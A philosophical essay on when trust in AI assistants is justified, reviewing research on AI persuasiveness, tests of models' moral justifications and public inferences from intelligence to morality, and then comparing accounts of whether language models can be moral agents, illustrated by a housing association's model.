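*Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling et al., 2024) distinguishes trust from reliance. To rely on something is to predict what it will do from what it has done, without considering its motives. To trust someone is also to expect something *of* them, because you believe that they wish you well or have made a commitment to you. Only this kind of trust can be betrayed. If a shelf collapses under your books, you may be annoyed, but it hasn't let you down in the way a friend does who promised to feed your cat and didn't.

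They add a third attitude, *confidence*. A patient who wakes up in a foreign hospital knows nothing about the surgeon's motives, but she may know that the surgeon has a licence and that inspectors visit the hospital. Her confidence rests on the rules and institutions around the surgeon, and the better these are, the less she has to trust anyone.

Surveys can measure whether people trust a model, but whether they should trust it depends on their evidence. Manzini and colleagues call trust justified when the person trusting has good reason to think it is deserved. If a tenant trusts the repairs system because its messages end with "Take care!", that trust is not justified, even if the system is excellent.

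Some writers deny that anyone can trust a machine. *Keep Trusting* quotes the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI ethics, as saying that "only humans can be trustworthy (or untrustworthy)". In *Should You Trust Your Voice Assistant?*, Stamatiou and Karakonstantis also consider the usual talk of trust in AI fundamentally misplaced.

Manzini and colleagues accept that current systems have no motives or commitments. They still want to speak of trust, partly because people feel that they trust their assistants, and partly because AI systems behave too unpredictably for "reliance" to fit. The second reason is weak. A farmer relies on rain even though it is uncertain, and it would be odd to say that she trusts it.

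*Caveat usor* (2023) offers a better reason. It treats trust as a cluster of attitudes, one of which is to stop questioning whether something is doing its job. A climber can trust a rope in this way without supposing that the rope cares about her. The practical question for language models is then when people may stop checking.

### What justified trust depends on

According to Manzini and colleagues, an assistant is trustworthy if it can do what it is supposed to do and is aligned with its users' values and interests. This requires a developer with both the skill and the motives to build such an assistant. All six researchers worked at Google DeepMind or Google Research, so the account applies to their own employer.

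They illustrate the second condition with an assistant that books holidays. The user thinks of it as a friend who knows her tastes, but it is designed to favour airlines and hotels that have paid for access. The assistant does its job well, but it serves someone else's interests.

Manzini and colleagues use "competence" to mean skill, so a burglar can be competent in their sense. Moral competence, as the roadmap defines it, is closer to their condition about values. Henselmans and colleagues cite Manzini and colleagues' account when they say that moral competence is necessary for public trust, but the account does not support so strong a claim. It requires an assistant to be aligned with its users but does not require it to respond to moral considerations.

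The missing step is that a tenant in the repairs queue can't tell from the model's good record alone whether it is aligned with her interests or has merely happened to serve them so far. She can tell if someone shows her that it responds to the danger described in a repair request and not to the request's tone. On this argument, people need evidence of how and why a model responds in order to trust it appropriately.

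### Instruments and inspectors

A nurse relies on a thermometer because it has been accurate before, and it would be unreasonable to demand more. Kara, writing for an institute for AI ethics in Munich, reports a similar view of AI from Simion and Kelp (2023), who hold that a system is trustworthy if it reliably fulfils its intended function within ethically acceptable limits.

For the repairs queue this seems about right, at least until tenants begin to write their emails differently.

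Suppose a housing association lets a language model decide which households move out of damp flats first. One family has a baby with asthma, and an old man down the corridor has been waiting for six years. A technician can check a thermometer against a more accurate one, but there is no equivalent standard for this decision, and experienced housing officers would disagree about it. If the association said the model was right 99 per cent of the time, that could only mean the model agreed that often with the people the association had asked.

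The phrase "within ethically acceptable limits" also brings back the question that reliability was supposed to avoid. Suppose the model makes few mistakes, but most of the families it wrongly passes over have foreign surnames. The overall error rate would not show this. An inspector would have to compare results across surnames or vary the surnames, which tests what the model responds to. A defender of reliability can reply that error rates for different surnames are simply a more detailed record. That is true, but people usually think to collect those rates by asking what the model ought to ignore.

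A different proposal is for people to rely on institutions to check whether a system deserves trust. Airline passengers assume that engineers, regulators and insurers have examined the engines, and that an airline that neglected safety would face serious consequences. Manzini and colleagues recommend a similar approach for assistants, with three levels of evidence. Developers would test the assistant and study how people use it. Companies would set up internal reviews and monitor their products after release. Regulators, auditors and professional bodies would check that developers and companies had done this, and give users a way to seek redress. Manzini and colleagues argue that in some cases such evidence could largely replace direct trust in developers.

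This would suit the tenant, who doesn't want to read about test emails. But inspectors need evidence too, and an auditor who sees only the error rate knows no more than the tenant does about whether the model will cope with a calm message about a gas leak. The threat of a lawsuit gives a company a reason to be careful, but it works best for harms that people notice, and a family that stays in a damp flat may never learn that a model misjudged their case.

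The institutions are also young, and Manzini and colleagues point out that the AI industry lacks the settled standards of older industries. Companies can improve their reputation by signing up to principles and often suffer little if they break them. Even METR had to rely on Anthropic's own material when it reviewed the company's risk report.

The public therefore does not have to see for itself how and why a model responds, but someone independent must where people cannot agree on a record of right answers or where conditions keep changing. The public needs reason to believe that this person can judge the evidence and would speak up if it were bad.

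### When an explanation persuades

The most obvious way to find out why a model put the baby's family first is to ask it. The model will give a clear and courteous answer, but the tenant will have to decide whether to believe it.

People are not very good at this. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, run between October 2025 and May 2026. The researchers preregistered their plans before collecting data. In three of the experiments, people discussed a British policy question by text with either a person or an AI trying to change their mind, and did not know which it was. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The human persuaders included members of the public, 19 professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies they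 expected to argue best and had three weeks' notice.

A conversation with a debater moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something non-political. Conversations with the models moved it by 4.6 points more than conversations with debaters did. In the fourth experiment, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

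The models' advantage seems to come from quantity. They wrote nearly 300 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models did no better than coached debaters. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of factual claims accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in persuasiveness, while the number of *accurate* claims accounted for only 75 per cent.

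People could hardly tell which claims were accurate. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people thought their partner had made things up. False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with the feeling of having learned a lot.

Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the models' persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The models had also been told to persuade, which a housing model need not be. Still, the results are a reason not to publish a model's explanations and leave the public to judge them. Readers' sense that an explanation was informative would be poor evidence that it was true, and a longer explanation might win more trust just by containing more claims.

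### Questioning the explanation

Henselmans and colleagues replace the reader's impression with a set of critical questions. They draw on the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton and his colleagues, who sorted everyday arguments into types, called *schemes*, and listed critical questions for each. For an argument from consequences, for example, one question is how likely the consequences are.

Suppose a model recommends moving the family before the old man because the damp could put the baby in hospital. The researchers would record the verdict, the reasoning before it and the justification given to the user. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, would identify the argument's scheme and adapt that scheme's questions to the case: how likely is the baby to end up in hospital, could a dehumidifier solve the problem, and what might happen to the old man in the meantime?

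The first model then answers. Two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, mark each answer on whether its claims are reasonable to believe, relevant, and sufficient grounds for the conclusion. They also mark the defence as a whole. The researchers run this whole process twice, once on the model's earlier reasoning and once on its justification. Nobody marks the verdict, so a model that put the old man first could score just as well.

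The researchers tested nine models on 200 dilemmas that have no clearly preferable answer. The judges found at least one outright failure in 18.2 per cent of the defences they scored. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed in 54.8 per cent of its defences and Llama 3.3 in 50.6 per cent, and together they accounted for about two thirds of the failures. No other model's failure rate exceeded 13 per cent, and GPT-5.4's was 1 per cent.

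Models seldom went off topic, and they contradicted themselves or abandoned their original argument in 2.1 per cent of the scored defences. Most failures were failures to give sufficient grounds. Defences with weak grounds used hedging words like "might" and "perhaps" about one and a half times as often as the rest.

Hedging can be truthful, as when a model admits under questioning that the damp might not put the baby in hospital. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their marking does not distinguish fair concessions from evasions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 may have defended its verdicts badly, or it may have been more candid than the other models about how hard the cases were. Claude also marked its own defences, but when GPT-5.4 marked them, it failed them at about the same rate on the measure responsible for most of the failures.

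The two judges agreed on whether a defence had failed 89.6 per cent of the time, and a person settled the disagreements. Because failures were uncommon, two judges who each failed 18 per cent of the defences at random would still agree about 70 per cent of the time. The agreement is therefore good, but less impressive than it first looks. Both judges were also language models, and their agreement doesn't rule out that a fluent answer could sway either of them.

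The justification written for the user was slightly weaker than the reasoning behind it for all eight models whose reasoning the researchers could score, though the average differences on individual questions were at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model could also see both texts when defending its reasoning, which may have helped. Every model changed the type of its argument in at least a fifth of the dilemmas. Arguments from consequences made up about 8 per cent of the reasoning but 16 per cent of the justifications, so a tenant who read only the justifications would overestimate how often the models had reasoned from consequences. Outsiders can read only GPT-5.4's justifications, because its reasoning is encrypted.

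Henselmans and colleagues conclude that the results count against a strong version of the facsimile problem, on which an imitation of moral reasoning would collapse once somebody challenged its individual steps. But a model that argues well may be able to defend a verdict whatever produced it, just as a barrister can answer hard questions on behalf of a client she believes is guilty. Researchers could test this by assigning each model the opposite verdict and questioning it again. If the marks stayed equally high, a successful defence would be evidence of skill in argument and almost no evidence of the basis for the original verdict. Henselmans and colleagues also note that the models they tested fail the conditions for coherent verdicts that they and Libert set out elsewhere.

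The test is more convincing as a way to rule out bad explanations. If an explanation contradicts itself or rests on a false premise, nobody should find it reassuring, however well it reads.

### From intelligence to good intentions

Most people will never see the results of such a test, so they must form their opinions from something else. They constantly hear that AI is becoming more intelligent. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett examined what people infer from this in nine preregistered studies with 3,895 participants, mainly from Britain.

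Myers and Everett start with the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that a system's intelligence and its goals can vary independently. If it is true, a highly intelligent system could have almost any aim, including a trivial or dreadful one. Some philosophers disagree because they think a sufficiently rational being would recognise moral truths and be moved by them. Myers and Everett do not try to settle this dispute, because they are studying what ordinary people assume.

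In four pilot studies, people read about an AI that was, or had just become, highly intelligent, or read experts' forecasts of how intelligent AI would be. Descriptions of greater intelligence led people to expect AI to be more moral. The first of the five main studies compared an AI called OmegaAI with a man called Tom. Some of its 695 participants read that experts had found one of the two to have extremely high or very low intelligence. These participants gave higher morality ratings when the description was of high intelligence. The description explained about 11 per cent of the variation in ratings, excluding variation explained by the study's other factors.

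In the second study, 739 people read about an agent with a low level of some trait and rated it. They then learned that a breakthrough had drastically raised that trait, and rated the agent again. When the trait was intelligence, they rated Tom's morality about 0.2 points higher than before on a seven-point scale, and OmegaAI's about 1.1 points higher.

Part of this inference may be reasonable, because a more intelligent system could well understand morality better. In the remaining studies, Myers and Everett therefore defined intelligence more narrowly, as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. They also asked separately about two parts of morality. The first was how well the agent understood moral norms, foresaw good and bad outcomes and explained its judgments. They call this "moral competence", but it is closer to what Lazar calls analytical competence. The second was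 *moral motivation*, or how much the agent wanted to avoid harm, help others and be fair.

People inferred both moral understanding and motivation from intelligence. In a study of 353 people, the agent's level of intelligence explained about 50 per cent of the variation in ratings of moral understanding and 16 per cent in ratings of motivation, again leaving other factors aside. The last two studies described an agent that suddenly became far more intelligent. In one, 362 people rated the agent before and after the change. In the other, 365 people said how much they expected each quality to change. The table gives the average changes, measured in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large.

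| Quality | AI, rated before and after | Human, rated before and after | AI, expected change | Human, expected change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Moral understanding | – | – | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Moral motivation | 1.07 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Trustworthiness | 1.05 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Danger | −0.17 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.20 |

In the study that took ratings before and after, ratings of moral understanding rose by about 2.4 points on the seven-point scale, with no significant difference between the AI and the human.

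The results for trust are the most worrying. People trusted Tom hardly any more when he became a genius, presumably because they have known clever people who were unkind, but they trusted a cleverer OmegaAI much more. In the final study, people who expected a larger gain in motivation also expected a larger gain in trustworthiness. After controlling for motivation, a larger gain in understanding was associated with slightly less trust. Many people seem to trust a cleverer AI because they assume that it means well, although the description covered only its ability to achieve its goals.

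In some studies, greater intelligence made the AI seem more dangerous, while in others it made no difference or made the AI seem slightly less dangerous. Myers and Everett suggest that people think a more intelligent AI can do more damage but has less desire to, and that these beliefs have opposite effects on how dangerous it seems. Someone can therefore trust a system and fear it at the same time, so a survey that finds public anxiety about AI does not by itself show that people are cautious about trusting it.

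OmegaAI is fictional, and participants knew almost nothing about it except how intelligent it was, so they probably relied on that to rate its morality. The effect could be smaller for a real chatbot, because people would also draw on their own experience and news coverage. The studies also did not measure what people would let an AI do.

The inference from intelligence to morality may be roughly correct at the moment. Myers and Everett cite evidence that more capable models tend to agree more with human moral judgments. They attribute this mainly to developers' safety work, which could stop while models kept getting more intelligent. People who believe that intelligence brings morality would have little reason to demand that this work continue.

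### From good prose to good character

People also judge models by what they write. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, asked 286 American adults to compare ten pairs of short passages. Each pair explained why an action, such as robbing a man at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, was or wasn't wrong. A philosophy student wrote one passage and GPT-4, a model from 2023, wrote the other. The researchers chose the best student answers from a class of 68, but used GPT-4's first attempt each time.

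At first the participants did not know that a computer was involved, and only seven guessed. They rated GPT-4's passages as more intelligent, rational, fair and trustworthy than the human-written ones, and their author as more virtuous and a better person. They saw no reliable difference in compassion. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative Moral Turing Test, a proposed standard that a machine meets if people consider its answers at least as moral as a human's.

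The preference was widespread but modest. The typical participant chose GPT-4 as more intelligent in only three more pairs than they chose the student, and as more trustworthy in only one more. GPT-4's passages were also about a quarter longer on average. The students were answering a question for an introductory course, so the result does not compare GPT-4 with people who give moral advice for a living. The studies with The Ethicist that May mentioned set a harder standard in that respect.

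The researchers then told participants that a computer had written one passage in each pair and asked them which one. Participants were right about 71 per cent of the time, and they most often mentioned word choice and length as the differences. Once they were looking for it, they could recognise the machine's style, which had earlier helped make the writer seem like a better person. Their average willingness to seek moral advice from an AI was 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 5. A person may therefore admire a model's answer without wanting to consult a model. It is unclear how long that reluctance will last, since most of these participants had seldom used a chatbot.

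Judging an author trustworthy from a few sentences about a robbery takes a surprising amount of inference. Freire and colleagues explain this inference by the fact that, until recently, only people could produce long, original and appropriate replies on almost any subject. Descartes thought this ability was the one reliable outward sign of thought. Anyone who learned to talk before about 2020 has long experience of such replies coming only from people.

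When text is coherent, responsive and emotionally expressive, readers tend to get the impression of a mind that understands and feels. Freire and colleagues call this tendency *linguistic pareidolia*, after the experience of seeing faces in clouds. As with the faces, the impression may persist even when people know better. People had this reaction even to ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that relied on superficial tricks, but its limits soon showed in conversation, whereas a modern model can sustain the impression for hours.

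Some psychologists trace such impressions to an old bias towards detecting agents. Mistaking a rustling bush for a leopard is much less dangerous than failing to notice a real one. But when somebody is deciding whether to take a chatbot's advice about a marriage or a lump, seeing a mind that isn't there can do the harm. Manzini and colleagues report that human-like behaviour may even make up for poor reliability in people's eyes, so experience of a model's mistakes will not necessarily correct the impression.

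Freire and colleagues acknowledge that a system may have some of the capacities people see in it. But the impression would be just as strong if it had none of them.

### Would publishing the evidence help?

Suppose a company truthfully announces that its model scored highly at listing the considerations that matter in moral dilemmas. The score is evidence of analytical competence. But if people infer good motives just from the ability to achieve goals, they are even more likely to infer them from a high score in ethics. They might then trust the model not to falsely write "no accidents" on an insurance form, though the score is almost no evidence of whether it would.

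On the other hand, some evidence would be hard to misread in this way. If the association told tenants that its model tends to put calm emails at the back of the queue, a sensible tenant with a gas leak would telephone instead of emailing. A finding like this corrects trust because it shows where the model fails and what to do about it. Companies have less reason to publish such findings than high marks, which is an argument for letting somebody else decide what is published.

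Auditors could also use evidence that would mislead the public, because they would know that a score for written analysis doesn't measure conduct. They could ask for the contrast cases and the failures, then tell tenants in a sentence or two which decisions still need a human check. Tenants would then be relying on the auditor's judgment and independence, so the auditor's record would have to be public.

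None of these studies tested how publishing a model's mark affects trust, but doing so would not be difficult. Researchers could show one group a model's high mark on written dilemmas, show a second group the same mark plus examples in which the model judged correctly and then acted badly, and show a third group nothing. Everyone would then choose which of twenty tasks to leave to the model unsupervised, including several at which it is known to fail. Myers and Everett's results suggest that the first group would hand over more of the tasks the model fails than the third group would. If so, publishing an accurate mark on its own would have increased misplaced trust.

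## When it is justified to call a language model a moral agent

People who trust a model because it seems to mean well assume that it can mean well. Suppose the housing association puts its model in charge of the inspection records. A manager tells the model to backdate a damp inspection so that the association appears to have met a legal deadline. The model declines and writes that a false date would be unfair to the tenants. A housing officer who sees the reply tells her colleagues that the model refused because it knew the request was wrong.

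A person who says that a model refused a backdating request for moral reasons is calling it a moral agent, since only a moral agent can act for moral reasons. The truth of this claim depends on what goes on in the model and on what agency requires, while the person's justification for it depends on their evidence. A single polite refusal is weak evidence, because a model that refused any request containing the word "backdate" would have written the same thing. The person might learn a great deal about how the model behaves and still have no good reason to call it an agent, if agency requires something that behaviour cannot reveal.

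Philosophers use "moral agent" in several senses, so they can easily misunderstand each other. Semler's doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), lists eight related ideas behind the phrase, from having moral obligations to being answerable to others, and distinguishes two kinds of moral agent. An eight-year-old who steals a friend's watch is a moral agent in the weak sense because she has done something wrong. A moral agent in the strong sense can also be fully responsible for what it does. The dispute about AI mostly concerns the strong sense.

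### Competence and agency can come apart

One of Semler's examples is MedEthEx, a 2006 program that gave advice on medical dilemmas. A medical ethicist trained it on cases with clear answers, estimating how far each option respected the patient's autonomy, avoided harm and did good. The program learned from these cases how to balance the three duties, and applied the result to new ones. Its answers within this very narrow domain depended on morally relevant considerations, so it had a little moral competence. But if it gave bad advice, nobody would think that it had acted badly, because it had no aims and no understanding that patients existed.

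One could object that the ethicist had already made the moral judgments before the program received its numbers. A better program might read the patient's notes directly, but that alone would not make it an agent. Moral competence concerns the process that produces an output, while agency also requires that the output be the system's own action, done for its own reasons.

A person can have analytical competence without practical competence. A landlord, for example, may know that his wiring could kill his tenants but leave it alone because electricians are expensive. He is a moral agent, though a bad one. If he were incapable of seeing a tenant's death as a reason against doing anything, his agency would be in doubt. Moral agency therefore seems to require some grasp of moral reasons but not good conduct. Semler makes the same point when comparing people with current AI: "Human imperfection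 is very different from AI incapability."

Good behaviour is therefore not in itself evidence of agency. A model that recognised that backdating the record would cheat the tenants, but did it anyway to please the manager, might be a better candidate for agency than one that refused by reflex.

### Four capacities without consciousness

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, imagines a team of philosophers and engineers who can give a robot any capacity they like except consciousness. By consciousness Semler means *phenomenal consciousness*, the felt side of experience, such as the way pain hurts. A mind can also be conscious in the thinner sense that information in one part of it is available for memory and reasoning elsewhere, and Semler accepts that moral agents need that. The argument that the team could still build a moral agent runs roughly as follows:

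1. A moral agent must be able to act, possess moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand morality.
2. Something without phenomenal consciousness could act.
3. It could possess moral concepts.
4. It could respond to moral reasons.
5. It could have moral understanding.
6. So, unless agency requires some further capacity that depends on consciousness, something without consciousness could be a moral agent.

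The second premise depends on the standard theory of action, which holds that an event is an intentional action if the agent's beliefs, desires or intentions cause it in the right way. Semler argues that these states often have no feel. A traveller who packs her passport for Zurich relies on her belief that Switzerland is a country, but the belief has no feel. Desires are a harder case because wanting something often does have a feel. Semler replies that a lecturer can want a pen for the whiteboard because she wants to share her knowledge, without any sensation accompanying either desire.

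On Semler's account, possessing a moral concept means being able to use it accurately and flexibly. For example, someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. The obvious difficulty is the concept of pain, which a robot without consciousness could know only from the outside. But we often think about other people's pain from the outside, and a robot could know that people try to avoid pain, that causing it is bad, and how it changes their behavior.

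The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno thinks this is not enough. He compares moral wrongness to the colour red. A blind person with a device that detects light frequencies could draw most of the right conclusions about colours, but would miss those that depend on how colours look, such as why some are calming. Someone without moral emotions would similarly miss part of what "wrong" means. Semler thinks this standard is too demanding. The blind person still has the concept of red, and she can learn that blue calms people and even why.

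Responding to moral reasons has three parts, which the inspection record illustrates. The model must notice that the tenants stand to lose a legal claim. It must treat this as a reason against the false date. It must also be able to adjust what it does, so that it would correct the date if somebody had simply mistyped it. Feelings often help people with all three. Semler points out that feelings also mislead, and that we would not call a woman unresponsive to moral reasons merely because she made a series of sensitive decisions without feeling anything.

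Semler borrows a list of abilities involved in moral understanding from the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation, give one in her own words, and move from the reasons to the verdict and back. She can also do this for similar cases. The list does not include feeling. Semler also distinguishes representing what another person feels from feeling it oneself, and holds that representing it gives an agent all the information it needs.

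Many of Semler's examples concern conscious people who feel nothing in connection with one particular belief or decision. This weakens the argument, because the examples show that a mental state need not feel like anything, but not that a being with no feelings at all could have such states. Semler accepts that the claim about understanding is partly speculative, because no such being exists, and concludes only that anyone who thinks agency requires consciousness must explain which capacity requires it and why.

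### What an unfeeling agent might lack

Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, starts from conditions much like Semler's but reaches the opposite conclusion. For Himma, a moral agent must choose its acts freely and know right from wrong. That knowledge requires understanding concepts such as "permissible", grasping basic principles, recognizing the facts that make a principle relevant, and being able to apply it to clear cases. Himma thinks each of these capacities presupposes consciousness, while acknowledging that the conditions do not mention it. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, call this the standard view.

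Himma's most definite argument is that moral agents are accountable for what they do, and that it makes sense to praise or censure only beings that can feel things like pride and shame. If the model had falsified the record, nobody could have made it feel ashamed, so by this argument it would have made no sense to censure it.

Semler replies that some kinds of praise would then be pointless, such as praise meant to make the agent happy, but that the agent could still deserve praise. We blame tyrants who died centuries ago, though our censure can't affect them. Himma could answer that the tyrant was able to feel shame when he committed his crimes. The disagreement then depends on what blame is. An unfeeling agent could deserve blame if blaming someone means judging that he acted badly and for bad reasons, but not if it means demanding that he feel the wrong he did. Semler concedes that the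 argument won't persuade anyone whose theory of responsibility centres on emotion.

In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) describes a being that behaves exactly as people do, giving to charity and betraying its friends, but feels no pleasure, pain, sympathy or guilt. If a woman asks a moral zombie to get off her foot because it hurts, the zombie will move. Véliz doubts that it moves for the reason she gave, since it has never felt pain of any kind. People who have never given birth can still sympathise with a woman in labour because they have felt other kinds of pain.

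Véliz also argues, following David Hume, that belief alone moves nobody to act morally. For something that feels nothing, values are at most "items on a list", perhaps with numerical weights. Such a thing does not value anything, so it cannot act for moral reasons.

Semler objects to the first argument that we can extrapolate little from our own feelings. Having been sad does not teach someone what depression is like, and a depressed friend may resent the suggestion that it does. Nobody knows how it feels to be an injured octopus, yet we understand why it is wrong to injure one, because we know that the animal suffers and that suffering is bad.

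Véliz can reply that people who consider the octopus already know what it is for something to hurt. No human case could test this properly, because even people born unable to feel physical pain know fear and disappointment. But Véliz's argument is much stronger for some wrongs than for others. Someone who had never felt pain would plausibly miss something about torture, but it is less clear how having felt pain helps anyone understand what is wrong with backdating a record, which could deprive tenants of a claim they never hear about. To cover fraud as well as cruelty, Véliz needs the second argument, that nothing matters at all to a being without feelings.

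Semler answers that argument by saying that a robot could have desires without feelings. It could want other people to be well and act on that desire. It might even have fewer selfish desires than we do, since it would get no pleasure from satisfying them. Véliz considers talk of an algorithm's "drives" figurative. The two mean different things by desire. Semler means a state that combines with beliefs to produce action, while Véliz thinks a desire must also make something matter to the one who has it.

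Some of Véliz's supporting claims are out of date. The claim that people can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons, was reasonable in 2021. A manager can now tell a language model that the inspector wrote down the wrong day, attach her diary, and see the model revise its assessment of the record, or at least change what it does. Language models also do not depend on lists of exceptions, unlike the machine in Véliz's example, whose programmer tells it never to make people cry and then has to add an exception for vaccinating children. Neither change shows that models feel anything, so Véliz's central argument still stands, but the limitations of machines now give it less support.

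### Sampling, choosing and commitment

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, asks whether a model's words mean anything to the model. Philosophers call being about something *intentionality*. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature of the room only because people use it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned, but it hasn't made a mistake. A woman who thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken if the animal is a fox, because her thought is about the yard for her, however anyone else interprets it. Keshet calls the thermometer's intentionality *derived* and the woman's *intrinsic*.

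Keshet holds that responsibility requires an agent whose actions express commitments. We blame a man who deliberately deceives someone, but not one who injures someone during an epileptic seizure. To have commitments, an agent needs intrinsic intentionality and the ability to regard its actions as its own, and in Keshet's view responsibility requires no free will beyond this. Language models have neither, so they are not responsible for anything.

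The title refers to the random draw that usually picks each token from the model's probabilities. Suppose that, after the manager's request, tokens that begin a refusal have a combined probability of 80 per cent and tokens that begin a compliant answer have 20 per cent. If the model refuses in one run and complies in the next, the only difference is the draw, which is nothing like making a decision.

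Keshet is right about this, so the variation in a model's answers does not show that it makes choices. But developers can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token, and nobody thinks that would settle whether the model is an agent. If the model weighs reasons at all, it does so earlier, in the calculation that produces the 80 and 20 percent probabilities, so the argument against agency has to address that calculation.

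Keshet argues that the calculation reflects only statistical patterns in language. Training rewards a model for predicting text, and its tokens get their significance from their relations to other tokens, with no independent contact with the world. Models that also process images and sound still rely heavily on text. Keshet draws on the philosopher John Searle, who argued that following rules for manipulating symbols is not enough to understand them.

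This description fits pretraining better than later stages of training. Keshet writes that training does not involve sampling, but in reinforcement learning a model learns from attempts it has sampled itself. The objective of predicting text also doesn't determine what a network builds to meet it. For instance, the model trained only on Othello moves formed an internal board. Keshet could say that only the researchers interpret it as a board. But Keshet also allows that physical processes might realise intrinsic intentionality, as they presumably do in brains, and so needs to explain what brains have that networks lack. Contact with the world through senses and movement is one candidate, though a robot could have much of this contact.

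Keshet also argues that a model may write in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and in another justify breaking them, with no capacity to reconcile the two. People are inconsistent too, and developers can make models more consistent, so Keshet needs to show that even a perfectly consistent model would not be bound by its earlier words. If the officer asks tomorrow whether the model stands by its refusal, the model can use the log to answer yes, but so could a new employee who had never met the manager. It is hard to say what would make the refusal the model's own, and this seems a better reason than sampling to doubt that the model is a moral agent.

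### Functional roles and observable conduct

A *functionalist* thinks a mental state is defined by what it does. The belief that a flat is damp is whatever state results from evidence such as black patches and inspectors' reports, and leads someone who wants healthy tenants to order repairs. On this view, anything with states in those roles has beliefs, whether it is made of neurons or numbers.

Keshet replies that a system can match a person's inputs and outputs without its states meaning anything to it. This is a good reply to someone who looks only at behaviour, but functionalists also care about what happens between input and output. For example, two models might send the manager identical refusals even though only one has a state that works like a belief about the tenants. Against this stronger view, Keshet says that functional organisation is still not enough without intrinsic meaning,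 but functionalists deny this, and neither side has an argument that should persuade the other.

*Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) gives a more cautious functionalist account. It proposes functional conditions under which an AI system could have its own morality, but leaves open whether full moral agency also requires consciousness or a body. On this account, the housing officer could say that the refusal came from the model's own values without implying that the model was responsible for it.

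The philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders would call a system a moral agent without examining its internal workings, provided it interacts with its surroundings, changes its own state without direct prompting and adapts. Semler objects that this changes the meaning of "moral agent" without explaining why the change is needed. A patch of ice can break a pedestrian's back without having done anything wrong, and the same may be true of a more complicated cause of harm.

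Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, also wants to judge language models by their observable conduct, using ten criteria that include sensitivity to context, openness to correction and moral imagination. But Brophy assumes that the models have no moral agency and only simulate it. The criteria are meant for deciding questions such as whether a driverless bus may carry passengers. It is sensible to separate such decisions from the question of moral agency, because a housing association that has to decide whether a model may keep its records can't wait for philosophers to agree about intentionality. But it would be a mistake to treat meeting the criteria as evidence that the bus is a moral agent.

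Behdadi and Munthe would replace the question about agency with the practical question of how far we should include artificial systems in the practices in which we normally hold each other responsible. In the thesis, Semler answers that we can't decide this well without asking what the systems are capable of. For example, a woman who grows fond of a voice on the telephone will change her attitude when she learns that it is a recording. Her feelings were real, but the recording never had the capacities that would have made them appropriate.

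### A child, a psychopath, a corporation and a language model

To make the accounts easier to compare, the table applies them to the same cases and gives the condition that decides each one. Some verdicts are the philosophers' own, while others, including all of Keshet's except the last, are what their principles seem to imply.

| Case | Semler | Himma | Véliz | Keshet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toddler | No: lacks moral concepts | No: does not know right from wrong | No: feels, but lacks moral understanding | No: cannot yet answer for actions |
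| Psychopath | Can do wrong, but may not respond to moral reasons | Probably yes: knows the rules | Not fully: lacks moral emotions | Probably yes: has commitments |
| Corporation | Open: depends on whether the group itself acts | No: not conscious as a group | No: does not feel as a group | Probably no: meaning comes from its members |
| Current language model | No: lacks mental states | No, if it is not conscious | No: does not feel | No: intentionality is derived |

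A toddler who shares his toys only so that others will play with him can act, but he isn't acting for a moral reason. An older child has moral concepts and can do wrong, yet Semler thinks the child's understanding is too undeveloped for full responsibility. Semler applies the same reasoning to Huckleberry Finn, and so withholds the praise Arpaly gives him.

The accounts disagree most about psychopaths, who often know which acts other people consider wrong and can discuss them fluently. Véliz takes them as evidence that intelligence without moral emotion is not enough for agency, and mentions research that links callousness to a high tolerance of pain. In the thesis, Semler writes that a psychopath can do wrong but fails to treat moral facts as reasons. The later article leaves open whether psychopaths are moral agents. They may be agents who behave badly, and if they aren't agents, the cause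 could be their poor control over their own conduct rather than their lack of sympathy. Psychopaths differ from other people in several ways at once, so their example cannot show which deficit matters.

A corporation such as a housing association has no feelings of its own, though its members do. If the association itself can hold beliefs and carry out plans, as some philosophers think groups can, Semler has no objection to calling it an agent. Véliz would count only its members as moral agents.

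On all four accounts, current language models are not moral agents, but the reasons differ, so different discoveries would change these conclusions. Evidence that a model had real beliefs and intentions would remove Semler's first objection without affecting Véliz's. Formosa and colleagues deny that current AI has even the basic agency of a bacterium, which moves towards food and away from danger, because they say an AI system only pursues objectives that its designers gave it. But a bacterium's objectives come from evolution, and it cannot revise them either. Formosa and colleagues still allow that a future system without consciousness could have a limited form of moral agency if it could weigh moral considerations across a wide enough range of new cases.

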